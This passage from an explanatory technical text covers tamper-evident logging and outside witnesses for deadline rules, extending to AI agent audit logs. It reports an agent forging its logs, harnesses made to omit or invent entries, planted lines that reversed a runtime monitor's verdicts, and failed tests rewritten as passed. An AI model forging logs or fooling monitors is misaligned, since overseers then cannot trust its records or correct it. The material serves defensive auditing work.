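Ten-minute anchors are therefore useless for the 30-second rule, while daily anchors suit a 15-day reporting deadline. Even ten-second anchors leave a loophole, because a company could immediately delete the record of any call that arrives while all its staff are busy, without waiting to see whether the answer is late.

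With anchors added, the defences compare as follows for the five changes. The last column applies to chains and trees alike.

| Change | Hash chain alone | Keys erased after use | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer(c2) moved to 09:00:38 | Only if the forger cannot recompute the hashes | Detected if the break-in came after 09:00:52 | Detected if an anchor from 09:00:38 or later preceded the change |
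| call(c2) deleted | Only if the forger cannot recompute the hashes | Detected if the break-in came after 09:00:10 | Detected if an anchor already covered the call |
| answer(c3) inserted | Not detected | Not detected if the intruder has the current key | Detected if an anchor from 09:01:45 or later preceded the change |
| Log cut at 09:00:39 | Not detected | Not detected from the remaining tags | Detected if an anchor covered a later entry |
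| Arrival of c2 written as 09:00:25 | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

### A log with a deadline of its own

A company that skips an anchor can keep rewriting its log, so someone has to check that each anchor is followed by another within a time limit g. This requirement is itself a bounded response property, □(anchor → ◇(0,g] anchor), where each anchor is the response to the previous one.

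*Certificate Transparency* is a much larger system with a deadline of this kind. It consists of public tree logs of certificates, the digital documents with which websites prove their identity to browsers. The logs make it possible to notice when an issuer has given a certificate to the wrong party. A log does not have to add a new certificate at once. It can return a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within the log's *maximum merge delay*, often 24 hours:

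□∀x.(promise(x) → ◇[0,24h] include(x)).

The log's operator cannot hide a breach by deleting the trigger, because whoever submitted the certificate has the signed promise. The operator signs and dates each new root. If a root from more than 24 hours after the promise does not cover the certificate, the signed promise and the signed root together prove the breach. An auditor needs all the entries to show that the certificate is missing, rather than just a short proof, because it could be anywhere in the tree. The logs are public, so anyone can download the entries.

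On an emergency line, the exchange could likewise send the dispatcher a signed receipt for each call, with its identifier and arrival time. If someone then deleted call(c2) from the log, the log would contradict the dispatcher's receipt. A receipt with the false arrival time of 09:00:25 would still have a valid signature, but it would go to the dispatcher, the one person who knows that the time is wrong.

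### Agent logs in 2026

Many AI agents have none of these protections. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines agents in the style of OpenClaw, a popular assistant that runs on the user's own computer and can install extensions from strangers. Most such agents keep a plain log file that a malicious extension or tool can overwrite. The researchers attacked four of them, allowing three attempts each. An attacker who could only send messages to the agent tampered with the logs of OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, but not Nanobot. Operating systems have long addressed this problem by letting programs add to a log file but not change what is already there.

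The agent itself may also forge the logs, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Surapani and colleagues cite a call by the US government's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence for logs that resist tampering by agent systems.

The *Agent Flight Recorder*, a prototype by Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combines several of the defences above. For each action it records what the model proposed, which automatic checks and which person approved it, what ran and what changed. It also records where the agent's information, its code and its authority came from. The recorder links these events in a hash chain and closes a batch after, for example, every 100 events. It computes a tree root M for the batch and combines it with the previous result:

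Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁).

Only the 32-byte Rₜ and a pointer to the previous anchor go on a public blockchain. The company keeps the details of each event encrypted under a separate key, so it can disclose some events to an auditor without revealing the rest.

The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 invented events at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows how often each version of the recorder detected the tampering.

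| Tampering | Plain log | With hash chain | With trees | With anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second version of the history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last event, because no later event contained its hash. These figures overstate how well the chain and the trees detect tampering. The results for the last two events imply that the simulated forger did not recompute any hashes, which a company rewriting its own log would do. Only the anchors help detect tampering by such a company.

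Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, a negligible difference next to the time a tool call takes. Each event used 512 bytes instead of 272. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the prices.

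At those prices, anchoring the emergency line's log every ten seconds would cost about $20 a day on the cheaper network. But the company would have to close its batches on a timer, because a line with 10,000 answered calls a month produces an entry every two minutes or so and would take more than three and a half hours to fill a batch of 100. A blockchain is also more than this case needs. The researchers see its advantage in disputes between organisations that never agreed on whom to trust. A company and its regulator can agree in advance on a time-stamping authority, or the company can send its hashes to the regulator.

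Tamper-evident logs can comply with rules on deleting personal data. The service in *aiAuthZ* erases the contents of old entries but keeps the hashes, the decisions and a note of the erasure, so the hash chain stays valid. Checking a response deadline after erasure would also require keeping the timestamps and identifiers.

### Unchanged but false

No defence in the comparison detects the false arrival time of c2. Suppose that the call arrived at 09:00:25 in one history, and that in another it arrived at 09:00:10 but the exchange recorded 09:00:25. The entries, hashes, tags and anchors are the same in both histories. Any monitor that reads only these must give the same verdict in both, so a firm verdict would be wrong in one of them.

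*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) uses an argument of this form to prove that a valid log need not be complete. The proof starts with any history in which an agent obeyed its rules and adds one forbidden action that the agent's software never logs. The signed entries do not change, so every check still succeeds. Signatures, chains and anchors of the company's own entries therefore cannot show that every action followed the rules.

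Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on a coding agent called aider. An AI agent's *harness* is the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, and it normally also writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to aider's harness and made the harness log falsely, leaving out a reply by the model in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain was valid in all 28 runs. The researchers also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them.

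Logs can be incomplete even when nobody intends it. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one series of runs with the unmodified program, 19 of 28 logs looked complete but lacked tool calls that the model had made.

An attacker may also get false information into a log that accurately records what an agent received, for example by emailing the agent invented account details. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested this attack on rules that accept a payee or email recipient who has appeared earlier in the log. The researchers added one planted line to each run that these rules had flagged. The most effective forms of the line reversed the verdict in 94% of 403 banking runs and 99% of 203 office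 runs. No model was involved, so the test measured only the line's effect on the monitor.

The fix was to accept a name only from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. This reduced the reversals to zero in both groups without changing the number of attacks detected or false alarms. The result holds for the attacks tested, but the fix would not stop an attacker who can fake the lookup or has taken over the tool that answers it.

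The same precaution applies to deadlines. An event mapping should take answer(c2) from the exchange's record of the call, not from someone's message that staff picked up at 09:00:35.

### Independent witnesses

The reply to a log that may be false is a second record that the company does not write. For the emergency line, the dispatcher's own telephone system can provide one. It would expose most of the five changes:

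| Change to the company's log | What the dispatcher's record shows |
|---|---|
| answer(c2) moved to 09:00:38 | A wait of about 42 seconds |
| call(c2) deleted | A call that is missing from the company's log |
| answer(c3) inserted at 09:01:45 | Whether anybody had picked up by then |
| Log cut at 09:00:39 | The late answer to c2, and the call c3 |
| Arrival of c2 written as 09:00:25 | A call that began at about 09:00:10 |

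The dispatcher's system times the start of the call and the answer on the same clock, so skew between the two organisations' clocks does not affect the measured wait. But the wait may include a few seconds in which the network was still connecting the call. The system may also log a recorded greeting as the answer, in which case only a recording of the call would show when a person spoke.

Dai and colleagues measured how well a second record works for AI agents. Their test environment kept its own log of the messages between harness and model and of the programs that ran. They compared it with the harness's log, treating entries missing from the harness's log as omissions and entries found only there as inventions or alterations. The comparison exposed all 28 false logs that the hash chain had passed. In a later test, with comparison rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and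 raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier set, a majority of three people reading without a second record noticed only 37% of the alterations.

Whoever ran the test environment controlled the outside log, so the researchers looked for a record that party did not control. A model's provider may store its own copy of each call. The researchers retrieved one provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the outside log exactly.

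A record of messages is not enough to detect tampering if the harness also gives the model false results. In a further experiment, a program changed failed software tests to passed ones before the results reached the model or the log, so the record of messages contained the same false results. The record of programs still showed that the tests had failed, and it revealed the tampering in all 11 runs in which a test had failed. A record is most useful when it is made where the action takes effect. For a driverless car, that would mean checking the car's position as well as the command to move.

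One reliable outside record can prove a violation, but proving compliance requires records of every call. If one dispatcher's system shows that c2 waited 42 seconds, the company broke the rule, whatever the other records contain. To show that the company kept the rule all month, an auditor needs a witness that no call can bypass. The telephone carrier that connects calls to the company's number is a good candidate, because its list of incoming calls doesn't depend on which dispatchers complain. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes similar witnesses for AI agents, at points such as tool calls and messages between agents, and numbers the records in each channel sequentially so that omissions leave visible gaps.

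A second record can reveal a discrepancy without explaining it. In an invented case by Zhao and colleagues, a company's signed log shows that an agent sent three emails with attachments to outside addresses, while the mail server recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on that email stays open until the server records which program sent each message. Witnesses can also be wrong or biased. A dispatch centre in a dispute with the company has reasons to exaggerate a wait, so it should anchor its log too.

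For legal reporting deadlines, the regulator that receives the report can reliably confirm when it arrived. The time of the trigger is harder to confirm. A customer who complained by email has a dated copy, which helps to show when the company could first have known about the problem. If an employee discovers the problem alone and writes nothing down, no outside record exists.
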